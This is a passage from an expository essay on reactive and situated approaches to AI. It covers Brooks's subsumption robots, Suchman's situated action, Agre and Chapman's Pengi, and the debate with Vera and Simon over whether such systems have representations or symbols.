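Brooks also claimed that a Creature has no central control and that observers impute one to it. For example, his robot Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps but did neither. A program in his laboratory followed moving objects by switching between two unreliable visual routines, one that tracked a patch of the image and one that detected motion. It chased a black bin on a string, a drinking mug and a pink plastic flamingo. To an observer, it was clearly following a particular object, but the program had no representation of identifiable objects.

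Herbert Simon's example of an ant crossing a beach, in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), shows why such mistakes are easy to make. The ant may just be heading in one direction and turning aside at each pebble or steep slope, but someone who saw only a drawing of its irregular path might suppose that it had worked out a complicated route. On a smooth floor the same ant would walk nearly straight, so much of the complexity in its behaviour comes from the beach. Likewise, Allen takes a winding path around a cluttered laboratory because a few forces steer it around the furniture.

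Simon's ant example undermines the inference from complicated behaviour to a complicated mechanism, and so undermines much of the casual evidence that robots contain plans and maps. It gives no reason to think that the mechanism is always simple. Simon suggested that the point might apply to people, yet he remained a leading advocate of symbol systems. Brooks complained that within two pages Simon had narrowed the study of human behaviour to puzzles in which letters stand for digits.

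An observer who says that Herbert has a map is wrong, as an inspection of its processors would show, but that mistake doesn't settle whether Herbert is an agent. Calling it an agent is wrong only if agency requires a map, a plan or a central controller, which is the point in dispute. Brooks's own use of the word doesn't help, because at the end of the 1986 paper he described the control system as "a system of agents", by which he meant the modules inside the robot.

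### Memory in the robots

These robots are not purely reactive in the strict sense of the term, although people often cite them as examples. Brooks wrote in 1991 that a subsumption system "can certainly have state" and need not be purely reactive, and he described Allen's top layer as non-reactive.

Some single modules come close to being purely reactive. Collide sends a halt message whenever there is something dead ahead, whatever happened before. But even Allen's lowest layer has a little memory. Turn ignores commands while a movement is under way, so the effect of the same sonar readings depends on what the robot has already started. The second layer needs no memory to choose a heading at random, but it does need memory to keep to that heading for ten seconds. In the third layer, Integrate stores the total movement since the last search. Without that total, the robot could determine how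 far it had gone towards its target only if the sonar readings happened to reveal it.

Genghis's second layer, which made it walk without sensing, is even more clearly not purely reactive. A robot that doesn't sense has a percept that never changes, so a purely reactive system would hold its legs in one position for ever. Squirt, a robot of about 50 grams that hid in dark corners, waited for a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence and then moved towards where the noise had come from, so it had to store the direction throughout the silence.

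Connell deliberately pushed Herbert towards the strict sense by allowing no internal state to last longer than three seconds. But Herbert collected cans, so it had to behave differently on the way out and on the way back. Its navigation rules were of the form "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", and the distance between its fingers determined which set of rules applied. When its fingers were closed on a can, Herbert used the rules for going home. The hand served as one bit of memory, much as the disks did in the Tower of Hanoi, and had a similar weakness. If someone had taken the can away halfway home, Herbert would have switched back to the outbound rules.

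An argument about purely reactive systems in the strict sense therefore doesn't apply to Allen, Genghis or Squirt, and applies only approximately to Herbert. To cover the robots that started the dispute, the third premise of the argument against reactive agents has to use the looser sense of "reactive", which allows memory but no central symbolic model. Brooks's laboratory later built Toto, a robot that stored a map in the same kind of network.

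### Indoors, outdoors and in software

Brooks's robots had rarely been tested outdoors by 1991, so there is little evidence for the objection that their indoor success did not carry over. Brooks wrote that almost all of them had operated indoors, among people who had nothing to do with the research. This gave him "a certain degree of confidence" in his forecast that they could handle outdoor environments, with different processing for some of the sensors. But offices have flat floors and walls that reflect sonar, and the robots' simple reflexes may have relied on these features more than their designers noticed. Genghis did walk over rough terrain. For later prototypes of planetary rovers, however, the group built an artificial lunar surface, and Brooks acknowledged that this relaxed his rule against environments made specially for the robot.

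The road-following vehicles of the 1980s are some evidence for his view, since they drove outdoors without three-dimensional models. But they were not subsumption robots, and paved roads are fairly orderly.

*Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993), a reply to Brooks, disputes a different assumption, that studying complete agents in real environments requires building mobile robots. Etzioni accepted Brooks's aim of studying such agents for the sake of argument, but rejected his conclusion that AI researchers should therefore build robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, since it has its own uses and is not a simulation of something else. A program that works in one, which he called a softbot, can be a complete agent without a body. Softbots are cheaper than robots and easier to experiment on systematically. They also spare the researcher many problems of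 sensing and movement, which Etzioni considered hard but peripheral.

Brooks regarded those difficulties as central. He held that only a body forces a designer to face all the problems of acting in the world, and that symbols inside a machine can get their meaning only from physical contact with the world. Etzioni held that the output of a command can serve as a percept and issuing a command as an action, so the loop between agent and environment is already complete.

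Etzioni's example also weakens the link between real environments and reactive design. His group at the University of Washington was building a softbot for the UNIX operating system, and the work led them to study how to plan with incomplete information and how to alternate planning with acting, both of which are problems that deliberative agents face. If the softbot counts as a complete agent in a real environment, then operating in a real environment is not by itself a reason to do without plans.

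### What became of the approach

Gat writes that the subsumption architecture set off a "firestorm" of interest in autonomous robots. Brooks reported that critics complained the approach lacked an adequate theoretical justification. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he replied that nobody yet knew how to formalise the interaction between a robot and its environment, and that symbolic AI also relied on the hope that its results would generalise. He thought his approach could eventually account for all intelligence, including human intelligence, but called this an empirical question.

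Nothing Brooks's robots did came close to answering it. His approach survived as one method among others in robotics, and many researchers combined reactive layers with planners, which Brooks had declined to do. The approach was also used in biology. In *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*, Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney compared subsumption with evidence of layered control in vertebrate brains and found interesting parallels. Jordanous's historical review of *Intelligence without Representation* lists a 2016 robotics handbook chapter on behaviour-based systems and 2018 work on robots that keep formation while avoiding obstacles.

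The review also quotes some of Brooks's later remarks on the state of AI rather than on his old architecture. In 2012 he wrote that researchers were in an "intellectual cul-de-sac" because they modelled brains and computers on each other. In 2017 he compared the rush into machine learning with the bandwagons he had complained about in 1991, when many lines of research had become goals in themselves and few people remembered the reasons for pursuing them.

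## Situated action and improvised activity

While Brooks was building his first robots, a few other researchers came to doubt the planning view of action by watching people. Their challenge is in one respect harder to dismiss than his, because a critic can deny that a robot is an agent, but everyone agrees that people are. If people often act without following a plan, then following a plan can't be part of what makes something an agent.

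Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, called her alternative "situated action". *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) introduced it by comparing two navigators. A European navigator charts a course in advance and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, he first changes the course and then responds. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman argued that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, even when the person has a plan.

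### People and a photocopier

Her evidence came from a large photocopier that users found too complicated. She first spent about 20 hours in offices watching newcomers struggle with its written instructions, and found herself as confused as they were. For her main study, she used a copier with an "expert help system", a computer that guided the user through each job:

1. The system asks about the originals and the copies the user wants. The answers select a plan for the job.
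2. It displays the plan as instructions, one screen at a time. The last instruction on each screen is an action that the machine can detect, such as closing a cover, and this action brings up the next screen.
3. To choose a screen, the program starts from the final step of the job and works backwards until it reaches a precondition that doesn't yet hold. If a document is already in place from the previous job, the program skips the instruction to insert one.

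The system thus had a plan but checked the copier's current state at each step, much as someone using the perceptual strategy for the Tower of Hanoi checks the pegs. But it could detect little of what people did. Suppose the instructions on a screen are to position a page and close the cover, and only the cover has a sensor. If the user positions the page wrongly but closes the cover, the next screen appears anyway, and she naturally takes it as confirmation that she has done everything right.

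Suchman videotaped first-time users and encouraged them to work in pairs, because two people doing a job together tell each other what they think is going on. She transcribed the tapes in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine couldn't detect, what it could detect, what it did in response, and the designers' reasons for that response. Most of what helped her understand the users' behaviour was in the first column. In *On rereading*, Duguid (2013) writes that the interactions rarely went according to either the person's plan or the machine's.

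Suchman concluded from this and from earlier work in sociology that plans don't determine what people do, but are resources people use in working it out. She compared a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can look at it, but for the same reason the traveller can't rely on the map alone. Plans are vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which they will be used, so making them more detailed doesn't remove the need to look at those circumstances.

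The tapes are good evidence that a machine can't keep track of people by assuming that they are carrying out its plan. They are weaker evidence about people's own plans, because the users were all beginners, Suchman had picked tasks known to give beginners trouble, and somebody else had written the plan. Her example of the navigators also has limited implications for agency. The man from Truk has no plan, but he has a goal and can point towards it, so his case doesn't show that someone can act for a goal without representing it.

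### Plans as programs and plans as communication

Philip Agre and David Chapman, at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, learned from Suchman about the sociology behind her work and tried to turn it into working programs. Chapman had already proved theorems showing how hard planning is in general. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) distinguished two views of what it means to use a plan.

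If a plan is a program, the planner has all the intelligence, and a simple mechanism called an executive carries out the plan step by step. The executive checks the conditions that the planner has listed and hands control back to the planner if one of them fails. Agre and Chapman objected that such a system misses opportunities. A robot going to the kitchen to fetch a pen will detect that the kitchen door is shut, but it will go past a pen on a desk just outside because none of the conditions it checks has failed. The executive also has to work out which things in the room the plan refers to, which can take a lot of work. For example, it can't carry out the instruction PUT-ON(A, B) until it knows which of the blocks on the table is A.

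If a plan is a communication, using it is like following directions from a friend. Agre and Chapman gave three people one sentence of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. They were to cross Essex Street, which had no sign at that corner, and then go left up the hill. The directions left out a fence they would first have to get round. The missing sign bothered them, but all three found the station. "The hill" was enough because only one hill was visible from there. Similarly, when one of two expert video-game players shouted "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn left at once. She might first turn right to kill a monster that would otherwise have shot her in the back, and both players would still consider the instruction followed.

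The program view is a little too crude to describe every planning robot. In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) acknowledged that Shakey's executive could skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. But he and Chapman recognised that directions work only for someone who can already cross streets, recognise a subway station and get round a fence. The planning literature mostly took these abilities for granted, but a theory of action has to explain them.

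### Running arguments and deictic representation

Agre's explanation was that people continually decide afresh what to do next. He called this process a running argument, because at each moment there are different considerations for and against the possible actions. Reasoning everything out from the beginning each time would be very slow, but daily life is almost entirely routine, so the reasons for acting change little from one moment to the next. A program can therefore record the reasons behind each new conclusion and reach the same conclusion immediately whenever those reasons hold again. Agre wrote a program that did this in a simple simulated world, and it became faster as it recorded more reasoning.

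An agent can reuse earlier reasoning only if that reasoning applies to the objects it now faces. In a system like STRIPS, each object has its own name, so a lesson about CUP-37 applies to CUP-38 only if the system replaces the name with a variable and later works out what the variable should stand for. Agre and Chapman instead proposed deictic representation, which picks out a thing by its present relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing. Examples are "the cup I am drinking from" and "the bee I am attacking". Whatever the system can do with the cup it is drinking from, it can do with any cup in that role. These phrases are only the researchers' labels. The machine itself has just a signal that depends on the right object, with no parts that could be recombined.

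The method has drawbacks, and Agre described one from his own experience. At an outdoor café he put his coffee mug on his newspaper to stop it blowing away. When he later picked up the mug to drink, the paper began to blow away again. The mug had two roles, "my cup" and "my paperweight", and nothing connected them. The method also makes it hard to keep track of an individual, such as one especially dangerous bee among many that look alike. Agre replied that people can hardly do this either, as anyone can confirm by trying to follow one arbitrary monster through a video game. He accepted that unique names are sometimes useful, above all for people, but thought they belonged to natural language and should not be a basic element of representation.

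### How Pengi plays

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presented a program built on these ideas. It plays a version of the arcade game Pengo that Chapman recreated from memory. The player controls a penguin among bees and ice cubes. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube into it, but the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a cube into it. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until it hits something. The bees tend to fly towards the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, so a long plan soon goes out of date.

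Pengi has two main parts, a visual system and a central system. The visual system can perform about twenty operations, such as finding a moving object near the penguin or testing whether two things are in line. It also has six markers, which work like fingers placed on the screen. A marker on a moving object moves with it. The central system is a network of several hundred logic gates with no memory. On each clock tick, it receives the results of the visual operations and sends new requests to the visual system, along with three bits that control the penguin.

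Agre described the network as conducting an argument. One group of gates proposes an action, and another may propose a different action or raise an objection. Pengi takes a proposed action if no objection to it stands. Suppose that the penguin is at column 1, row 1 of a grid, an ice cube is at column 4, row 3, and a bee is at column 9, row 3, with the rows numbered upwards. (Pengi itself doesn't use coordinates.) Play goes roughly like this:

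1. Marker 0 has been on the penguin since the first tick of the game.
2. Marker 2 jumps between moving objects near the penguin. When it lands on a bee that is closer than the one Pengi has been dealing with, marker 1 moves to the new bee. The bee under marker 1 is the one that Pengi attacks or flees from.
3. Marker 3 tries nearby ice cubes. A cube will do as a projectile if it is stationary and there is only empty space between it and the bee, unless the bee is heading for the cube and is closer to it than the penguin is. This cube is about 3.6 squares from the penguin and 5 from the bee, so it passes.
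4. One group of gates proposes moving up, to get level with the cube, and another proposes moving right, towards it. The penguin can't move diagonally. An objection blocks the move to the right until the penguin is level with the cube, so the penguin goes up to row 3.
5. The proposal to move up now lapses and the objection disappears. The penguin runs right to column 3.
6. The penguin is next to the cube, so a further group of gates proposes a kick. The cube slides along row 3 and kills the bee.

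Pengi repeats these tests throughout. If the bee flies up to row 5 while the penguin is running, the cube no longer passes them and the attack stops, with no stored plan to cancel. If a more dangerous bee arrives, marker 1 moves to it and Pengi deals with that one instead.

Conflicts also arise over the visual operations. Pengi may need to check simultaneously whether the bee is near an obstacle and whether the penguin is near a cube, but each copy of an operation can perform only one such check per tick. Chapman and Agre gave some uses priority over others, and where that became too complicated they added a second copy of the operation. Agre called managing these conflicts the hardest part of building the central system. Pengi can also lose the game because of them, since in a busy fight it may not move marker 2 to a bee that is approaching from another side.

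Pengi's best trick looks even more like a plan. When no cube is in line with a bee, the penguin kicks one cube against another so that it stops in line with the bee, then goes around and kicks it again. A planner would store this as four steps, and its executive would make the final kick because it had reached step four, whereas Pengi makes that kick because a cube is in line with a bee. It would do the same if the cube had been there all along. Spector gives a simpler example in *Situated Activity*. The penguin has one rule for running away when a bee chases it and another for kicking through any wall in the way. Together, these rules make it repeatedly run and kick its way across the board, although neither rule specifies repetition.

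### What Pengi has and lacks

Pengi has markers and a set of categories defined relative to the player. It has no continually updated map of the board, no names for individual bees or cubes, and no procedure for searching possible sequences of moves. Vera and Simon nevertheless hold that the markers are symbols. Agre thought that Pengi does look ahead in a limited way. To find out where a sliding cube will stop, its visual system scans from the cube across the empty space in front of it and puts a marker on the first obstacle. This predicts one event from the picture on the screen. Unlike STRIPS, Pengi can't use the predicted arrangement as the starting point for a further prediction.

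Much of the system's foresight comes from its designers. Agre and Chapman knew that kicking one cube against another would help two moves later, so they built gates that respond to the arrangement that makes this possible. Agre openly acknowledged this, and pointed out that people who write planning programs also supply them with ways to break goals into subgoals.

Whether Pengi is purely reactive in the strict sense depends on where its boundary lies. The central network has no memory, but it receives the visual results from the previous tick as well as the current one, like the Atari programs that received several frames at a time. The markers also stay in place between ticks, so the whole system stores which bee it is attacking. The network is purely reactive only if the visual system counts as part of its environment and the percept includes the previous tick's results.

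Agre wrote that Pengi won from time to time and played a little better than he did. In Marick's *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman recalls that it could track more moving objects than people can but was much worse than a reasonably competent human player. Chapman and Agre moved on to other work before giving it many routines.

### Kitchens and other lifeworlds

The bees in Pengo work against the player, whereas people usually act in places that they and others have arranged to make their activities easier. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) presents a method for studying such places. A lifeworld is an environment described in terms of the customary activities in it. Cats and people who share a kitchen have different lifeworlds because a cupboard or a window sill matters to them in different ways. Conventions can also replace knowledge that would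 be hard to get. Nobody can see whether a tongue depressor is sterile, so hospital staff treat it as clean if it is in its paper wrapper and as dirty if it is in the bin.

Agre and Horswill's main example is Toast, a program that simulates a short-order cook. It divides most things in the kitchen into tools and materials. A tool, such as a fork or a pan, can always go back to its clean state. A material changes in a fixed order, so an egg goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked to burnt. The program picks a material it has already started, looks up the next action for it and checks whether the necessary tools are clean. If they are, it performs the action. If not, it cleans a dirty one. It stores no plan and no record of what it has done.

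In one run, the cook had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table and clean up. While the butter for the omelette was melting, it started the toast, and while the bread was toasting, it put cutlery on a plate. When the toast popped up, the cook buttered it and then poured the omelette mixture into the pan. At each step the cook simply found something that was ready for its next action, although an observer might suppose that it was following a schedule.

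A cook making several things at once would normally need memory, if only to record which one is in progress. Agre and Horswill showed how the arrangement of the kitchen can replace this memory. Suppose three fresh eggs lie in a row and the rule is to work on the leftmost unfinished egg. After the cook breaks the first egg, it is still the leftmost unfinished egg, so the cook beats it and then heats it. The order of the eggs therefore keeps the cook on the first egg until it is cooked, when the rule selects the second. Without some such order, a cook with an endless supply of eggs might keep starting new ones and never finish any.

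They proved that a rule of this kind reaches its goal from any situation in which some material can still be finished. The proof assumes that a material doesn't change when the cook leaves it alone, which they admitted is not a trivial assumption. An egg in a hot pan, for example, keeps cooking. The argument also depends on tools that can be cleaned and reused, so it explains success in well-ordered kitchens but explains little about strange or hostile places.

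### How much belongs to the agent

The cook's success depends only partly on what is inside it. Its lookup table contains the recipes, but the state of each egg shows how far the cooking has got, and the egg's position determines whether it is next. Agre and Horswill pointed out that agents also help create the order they rely on, by washing pans and putting things back where they belong. Observers had credited the agent's mind with remembering the task and keeping several jobs going, but some of this comes from the agent's relation with its surroundings.

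The cook can still be an agent distinct from the kitchen. Agre and Horswill wanted to avoid treating agents as isolated from their surroundings, but they also didn't want to merge the two into a single system. Like Simon's ant, their cook weakens the inference from orderly behaviour to an inner plan or model. The argument against reactive agents needs that inference if it is to cover people as well as machines. Its defenders can fall back on the weaker claim that the cook must represent the egg while looking at it.

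An orderly result is not always a goal. In the interview, Chapman describes a student household with a stack of mismatched bowls. People take a good bowl from near the top, wash it and put it back on top, so the best bowls gradually collect there. The outcome is reliable and useful, but nobody in the house intends it. Anyone who says that Pengi or Toast acts for a goal therefore needs some reason beyond the regular results of its behaviour.

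Critics of Pengi have pointed out how much information the game gives it. The program views the whole board from above, and in Agre's words "nothing is ever behind it". Its vision was also simulated, with the answers to its visual queries coming directly from the game's internal data. A human player sees the whole screen too, so the comparison with human play is fair in that respect. But someone making breakfast has to remember what is in the closed cupboard, and Pengi does not explain how people do that. Agre agreed that Pengi's play proved nothing about making breakfast, and expected other activities to require a central system with memory.

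People obviously plan, and none of these researchers denied it. Suchman later said, in a remark quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, that people definitely make plans and find them useful. Agre and Chapman wrote that many activities require plans, and that Pengi might need one if the game got harder. Agre and Horswill denied that anyone can live in a wholly reactive way in a real lifeworld. Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* makes the bolder claim that plans are not necessary or necessarily useful in activity, which is compatible with these statements if it means that some activity can do without plans. A few clear cases are enough to establish that much and to refute the view that every action carries out a plan. Agre also claimed that the use of plans is a relatively peripheral part of human life. That claim is about how often people rely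 on plans, which neither the photocopier tapes nor a video game can settle.

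## Whether these systems have representations

A system can have representations without plans. Pengi stores no plan, but it keeps a marker on the bee it is attacking. Herbert had almost no memory, but a signal inside the robot changed whenever something broke the beam between its fingers. If states like these are representations, the third premise of the argument against reactive agents is doubtful.

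The word "representation" has no settled meaning. Kirsh wrote that no one was quite sure how to analyse the statement that a state represents something. The uncertainty has lasted. In *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, Favela and Machery discuss their finding that neuroscientists and psychologists appear unsure which brain activity involves representation. The practical approach is to list what people have required of a representation and check each system against each requirement.

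### Five criteria

From the weakest to the strongest, the criteria are:

1. **Covariation.** An internal state varies with some feature of the world.
2. **Covariation that guides behaviour.** The state varies with the feature, and the system uses it in choosing actions. This is the thin sense of "representation".
3. **Standing in for what is absent.** The state guides behaviour in relation to something that the current percept doesn't reveal, such as a room out of sight.
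4. **Recombinable symbols.** The state has parts that the system can rearrange, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement.
5. **Concepts.** The system can apply the same property to different things, including things it has never found to have that property.

When a robot climbs a ramp, its motors warm up, so their temperature varies with the slope. The temperature therefore meets the first criterion, but it meets the second only if the robot also has a sensor that reads the temperature and slows the wheels.

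The fifth criterion, which comes from Kirsh, is having concepts. A creature with the concept "red" can grasp that both apples and paint can be red. Having concepts also lets a creature judge that the person in front of it is the one it met yesterday. Kirsh thought that chimpanzees certainly have such abilities, praying mantises certainly don't, and newborn babies largely lack them. He was willing to assume that anything with recombinable symbols has concepts, but he left open whether a system might have concepts without any identifiable symbols. The order of the last two criteria is therefore uncertain.

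Kirsh also described states that meet the second criterion but fall well short of the fourth. A vision system may record edges and depth gradients on its way to recognising an object. These records carry information explicitly, but only the next stage of visual processing can use them. The system can't store an edge in long-term memory or apply it to something else.

### A sonar reading and a marker

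Allen's sonar map is much like those records of edges. It varies with the positions of nearby obstacles, apart from some sonar errors, and two modules use it to stop the robot or push it away. A second later a new map replaces it, so it never stands in for an obstacle that the robot has stopped detecting. (Allen's record of how far it still has to travel does stand in for a distant place, so the robot as a whole does better than its sonar.)

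The map does have parts, since it holds a distance for each direction, and one module adds up their effects. But the parts stay in fixed positions, and no module can take "one metre to the left" out of the map and combine it differently. Brooks stressed that the messages in his robots are small numbers, usually 8 or 16 bits long, with no built-in meaning. The same number might be a distance on one wire and a heading on another, depending on the modules at either end.

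A marker in Pengi varies with the position of a bee or an ice cube and helps determine where the penguin goes. It rarely stands in for anything absent, because the whole board is always in view. The exception is the marker that Pengi puts where a sliding cube will stop, since the cube isn't there yet. Pengi can't recombine its markers freely. Its gates can use the fact that the marked bee is near the penguin, but a designer would have to add gates before the network could express that the bee is asleep or that it was near the penguin a minute ago.

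### Toto's map

Maja Mataric, a member of Brooks's laboratory, developed the robot Toto. *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (Mataric, 1990) describes its three layers. The lowest is a set of reflex-like rules that together make the robot follow walls and other boundaries. The second detects landmarks, such as a stretch of wall or a corridor, from how the robot has been moving. The third builds a map of the landmarks.

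The map is a graph, a set of nodes with links between neighbours. In an ordinary program the graph would be stored data, and a separate procedure would search it for a route. Toto has no such division. In Mataric (1990), in *Environment learning using a distributed representation*, each node is a group of small state machines of the kind found in Brooks's other robots, and all the nodes run at once. Brooks describes how they work:

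1. When the robot detects a new landmark, one of the unused nodes allocates itself to the landmark and links itself to the nodes for neighbouring places.
2. As the robot moves, the nodes predict which landmark should come next. They compare their predictions with what the landmark layer reports and with a rough estimate of position based on the compass. The node that matches becomes the node for "the landmark I'm at now".
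3. To send the robot somewhere, a higher layer excites the node for that place. The excitation spreads from node to node, adding up the length of the path as it goes.
4. When it reaches the current node, it brings a recommendation about which way to go. The robot sets off, the next node becomes the current one, and the excitation arriving there provides the next direction.

Suppose Toto is at landmark W and a higher layer excites Y. One route from W to Y goes through X (4 metres, then 3), and the other goes through Z (5 metres, then 6). The excitation reaches W through X with a total of 7 and through Z with a total of 11, so Toto heads for X. No module lists the steps of the route. If two places are excited at once, the robot goes to the nearer one.

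The node for Y stands in for something absent, since it guides the robot while Y is out of range of every sensor. The map is also a world model, because its nodes predict which landmark the robot will reach if it moves on. Brooks concluded that subsumption systems can make predictions, make plans of a sort, and have goals without central, manipulable or symbolic representations. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with his rejection of explicit goals inside the machine, since the excited node is an internal state that identifies the robot's destination.

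It is harder to decide whether the map is symbolic. Any free node can stand for any landmark, much as a variable can take any value, and the map's meaning depends on how its nodes are linked. These are two of the features that make a STRIPS formula symbolic. But Toto changes the links only in response to what it finds. It can't rearrange them to consider what would follow if the corridor led somewhere else, whereas a planner can do this by writing a different formula. Toto recognises a place when it returns, which is one of the abilities Kirsh associated with concepts, but it can't consider the possibility that an unexplored place contains a corridor.

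The table compares the three cases with a STRIPS formula such as AT(B, b).

| Criterion | Sonar map in Allen | Marker in Pengi | Landmark node in Toto | Formula in STRIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with the world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model is kept accurate |
| Guides behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stands in for what is absent | No | Only where a cube will stop | Yes | Yes |
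| Recombinable symbols | No | No | In part | Yes |
| Concepts | No | No | No | Yes, on Kirsh's assumption |

Toto was not typical of behaviour-based systems. According to *Abstract Behavior Representation for Dynamic Behavior Networks*, such systems can hold state and build distributed representations, but researchers have made too little use of this ability. Still, Toto shows that a system can have representations without a central symbolic model.

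### Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol

Brooks said that his robots had no symbols, and Agre and Chapman said that Pengi had none in the traditional sense. Vera and Simon argued in *Cognitive Science* that all of them were wrong. They define symbols as patterns that denote. Something is a pattern if the system can compare it with another, judge whether the two are the same, and behave accordingly. A pattern denotes a thing if the system can use the pattern to affect the thing or be affected by it, much as Newell and Simon's expressions designate objects.

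They argue that Allen meets this definition because it converts echoes into numbers, processes them and produces further numbers that drive its motors. They therefore call Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". They say Pengi's markers are symbols too, and must be internal because nobody has attached them to the bees on the screen. Even if someone had sprayed paint on the bees, the system would have to find and interpret the paint each time.

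Agre and Chapman denied that Pengi has traditional symbols because its deictic representations, such as "the bee that is chasing me", don't bind variables to particular objects. Vera and Simon answered that by this reasoning "that bee" and "she" would not be symbols either, yet nobody thinks English stops being symbolic when it uses pronouns. Their own program for the Tower of Hanoi has a symbol of the same kind, "the largest disk not on the goal peg".

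This answer rebuts the claim about variables, but it is weaker against the view that representations must be able to recombine. The word "she" can combine with any verb, while Pengi's signal for the chasing bee goes only to the gates its designers connected it to.

Vera and Simon also answered the psychologist James Gibson, whose work had influenced the situated action movement. Gibson held that animals directly perceive affordances, which are the actions their surroundings allow. A driver, for example, perceives a road as drivable without any intermediate processing. Vera and Simon pointed out that there is no "curving road" on the driver's retina. Many stages of processing turn the image into a simple signal, and only then can the driver apply a simple rule, such as turning left if the road curves left. The final step looks direct because so much processing comes before it. The driver isn't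 aware of that processing, but Vera and Simon saw no connection between being symbolic and being conscious. Their point applies well to Pengi, whose visual system skipped most of the processing by taking its answers from the game's internal data.

In their view, nobody had described a system that could act intelligently without at least rudimentary representations. The simplest case is a single rule that connects a symbol for a situation to a symbol for a response. They extended the claim beyond rules to wired-in connections. Such a connection need not be thought of as symbolised, they wrote, but the signals at its two ends still denote something. They also held that the information in DNA is certainly symbolic.

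A definition that covers all this is too broad to support the third premise or to count heavily against it. A vending machine that adds up coins has a counter whose pattern denotes the money paid so far. The machine compares this with the price, and the result determines whether a drink comes out. If that is enough for the machine to have symbols, then every reactive system has them and the third premise is false. But the second premise, that acting for a goal requires representations, then becomes too weak to separate a planner from a vending machine. Someone who wanted to deny that Allen is an agent would restate the argument with a stricter criterion for representations.

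Vera and Simon's account of a symbol *system* is stricter than their account of a symbol. Like Newell and Simon's, it requires a memory in which the system can build, store and modify complex structures. Allen has patterns that denote but no such memory. So Vera and Simon's argument shows that Allen uses symbols in their wide sense, but not that it has the abilities they considered necessary for intelligent behaviour.

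### Descriptions and mechanisms

The same issue of the journal carried several replies, including Agre's *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993) and Suchman's *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Both writers had warned in earlier work, which Vera and Simon quote, against mistaking a description of behaviour for the mechanism that produces it. Agre and Chapman had applied the lesson of Simon's ant to video-game players, and Suchman had made a similar point about plans. She held that a canoeist's plan for a route through rapids is a product of reasoning about the action and doesn't generate the paddling.

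Vera and Simon found the canoe example unconvincing. They wrote that a good plan includes a rough path and ways of getting back to it, and that it keeps the canoeist out of places where only quick reactions would help. The canoeist gives priority to rocks while they are close, then returns to the plan after passing them. This account of skilled canoeing is plausible, but it doesn't show that every action has a plan behind it, and Vera and Simon didn't claim that it does.

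Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action: A Neuropsychological Interpretation*, used the warning to criticize the definition of a symbol. He distinguished first-person representations, which an agent itself perceives and interprets, from third-person ones, which an observer finds by matching structures inside a system to things outside it. A shopping list is a first-person representation for the shopper, while DNA is a third-person one, because a biologist can read it as a code but the organism doesn't interpret it as meaning anything. Clancey thought Vera and Simon had confused the two, which he called a category error. More generally, he argued that structures in the brain are not the same kind of thing as the symbols people create and use in everyday life.

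Clancey accepted that symbolic models can describe behaviour well and even control a useful robot. But anything can be modelled with symbols, so a model's success is not evidence that the thing it models contains symbols. A meteorologist's program, for example, uses symbols to model a storm that contains none. Clancey also complained that the wide definition groups vending machines with cats and people, and asked what it explains. It does not help a robot designer choose between mechanisms.

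The charge of confusing description with mechanism is fair in the case of DNA, but less fair to Allen or Pengi. The map that people imagined inside Herbert existed only in their descriptions, but the number on Allen's sonar wire is physically present in the robot. Another module uses it, and the robot would hit things if someone cut the wire. Pengi's markers are also present in the system and affect what it does. An observer supplies the words "obstacle" and "bee", but the signals and their effects exist whether or not anyone describes them.

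Clancey's standard would also exclude systems that are not reactive. STRIPS matches and rewrites the formula AT(B, b), but only its programmers understand that the formula means a box is in a certain place. If only first-person representations count, the planner seems to have none either, and the argument against reactive agents would also rule out the standard example of a deliberative agent. *Situated cognition*, another article about the dispute, accepts that Vera and Simon rebutted many of their opponents' claims but argues that they overlooked an important reading of the arguments. It traces the debate to old puzzles in philosophy and psychology.

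### Information without symbols

One theory from the period, which the computer scientists Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling called situated automata theory, treats the meaning of internal states as an objective matter without requiring symbols. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling 1990) starts from all the courses of events that are possible given how the machine and its environment work. At a given moment, a location *x* in the machine, such as a wire or a register, carries the information that *p* if *p* is true at every possible moment when *x* has the value it has now. Rosenschein and Kaelbling write this as K(*x*, *p*).

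Suppose a robot gardener has a rain sensor connected to a single bit, *a*. The sensor never makes a mistake, and the ground in this garden is always wet when it is raining. Now *a* is 1.

1. At every possible moment when *a* is 1, it is raining. So *a* carries the information that it is raining.
2. At every possible moment when it is raining, the ground is wet.
3. Therefore, at every possible moment when *a* is 1, the ground is wet. So *a* also carries the information that the ground is wet.

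The general rule is that if K(*x*, *p* → *q*) and K(*x*, *p*), then K(*x*, *q*). The circuit doesn't apply this rule. It contains no formula about rain, no second bit for wet ground and no procedure for drawing conclusions. If a wire from *a* slows the wheels, the robot drives carefully on wet ground. The designer did the reasoning that justifies this design.

The theory also applies to memory. Suppose the ground stays wet for at least ten minutes after the rain stops. The designer adds a timer, *b*, which is set to 10 whenever *a* is 1 and otherwise counts down by one each minute. As long as *b* is above zero, the ground is wet. The sensor may be dry by then and the robot may have no other way to detect the water, so *b*, though only a number in a counter, stands in for something the percept doesn't reveal.

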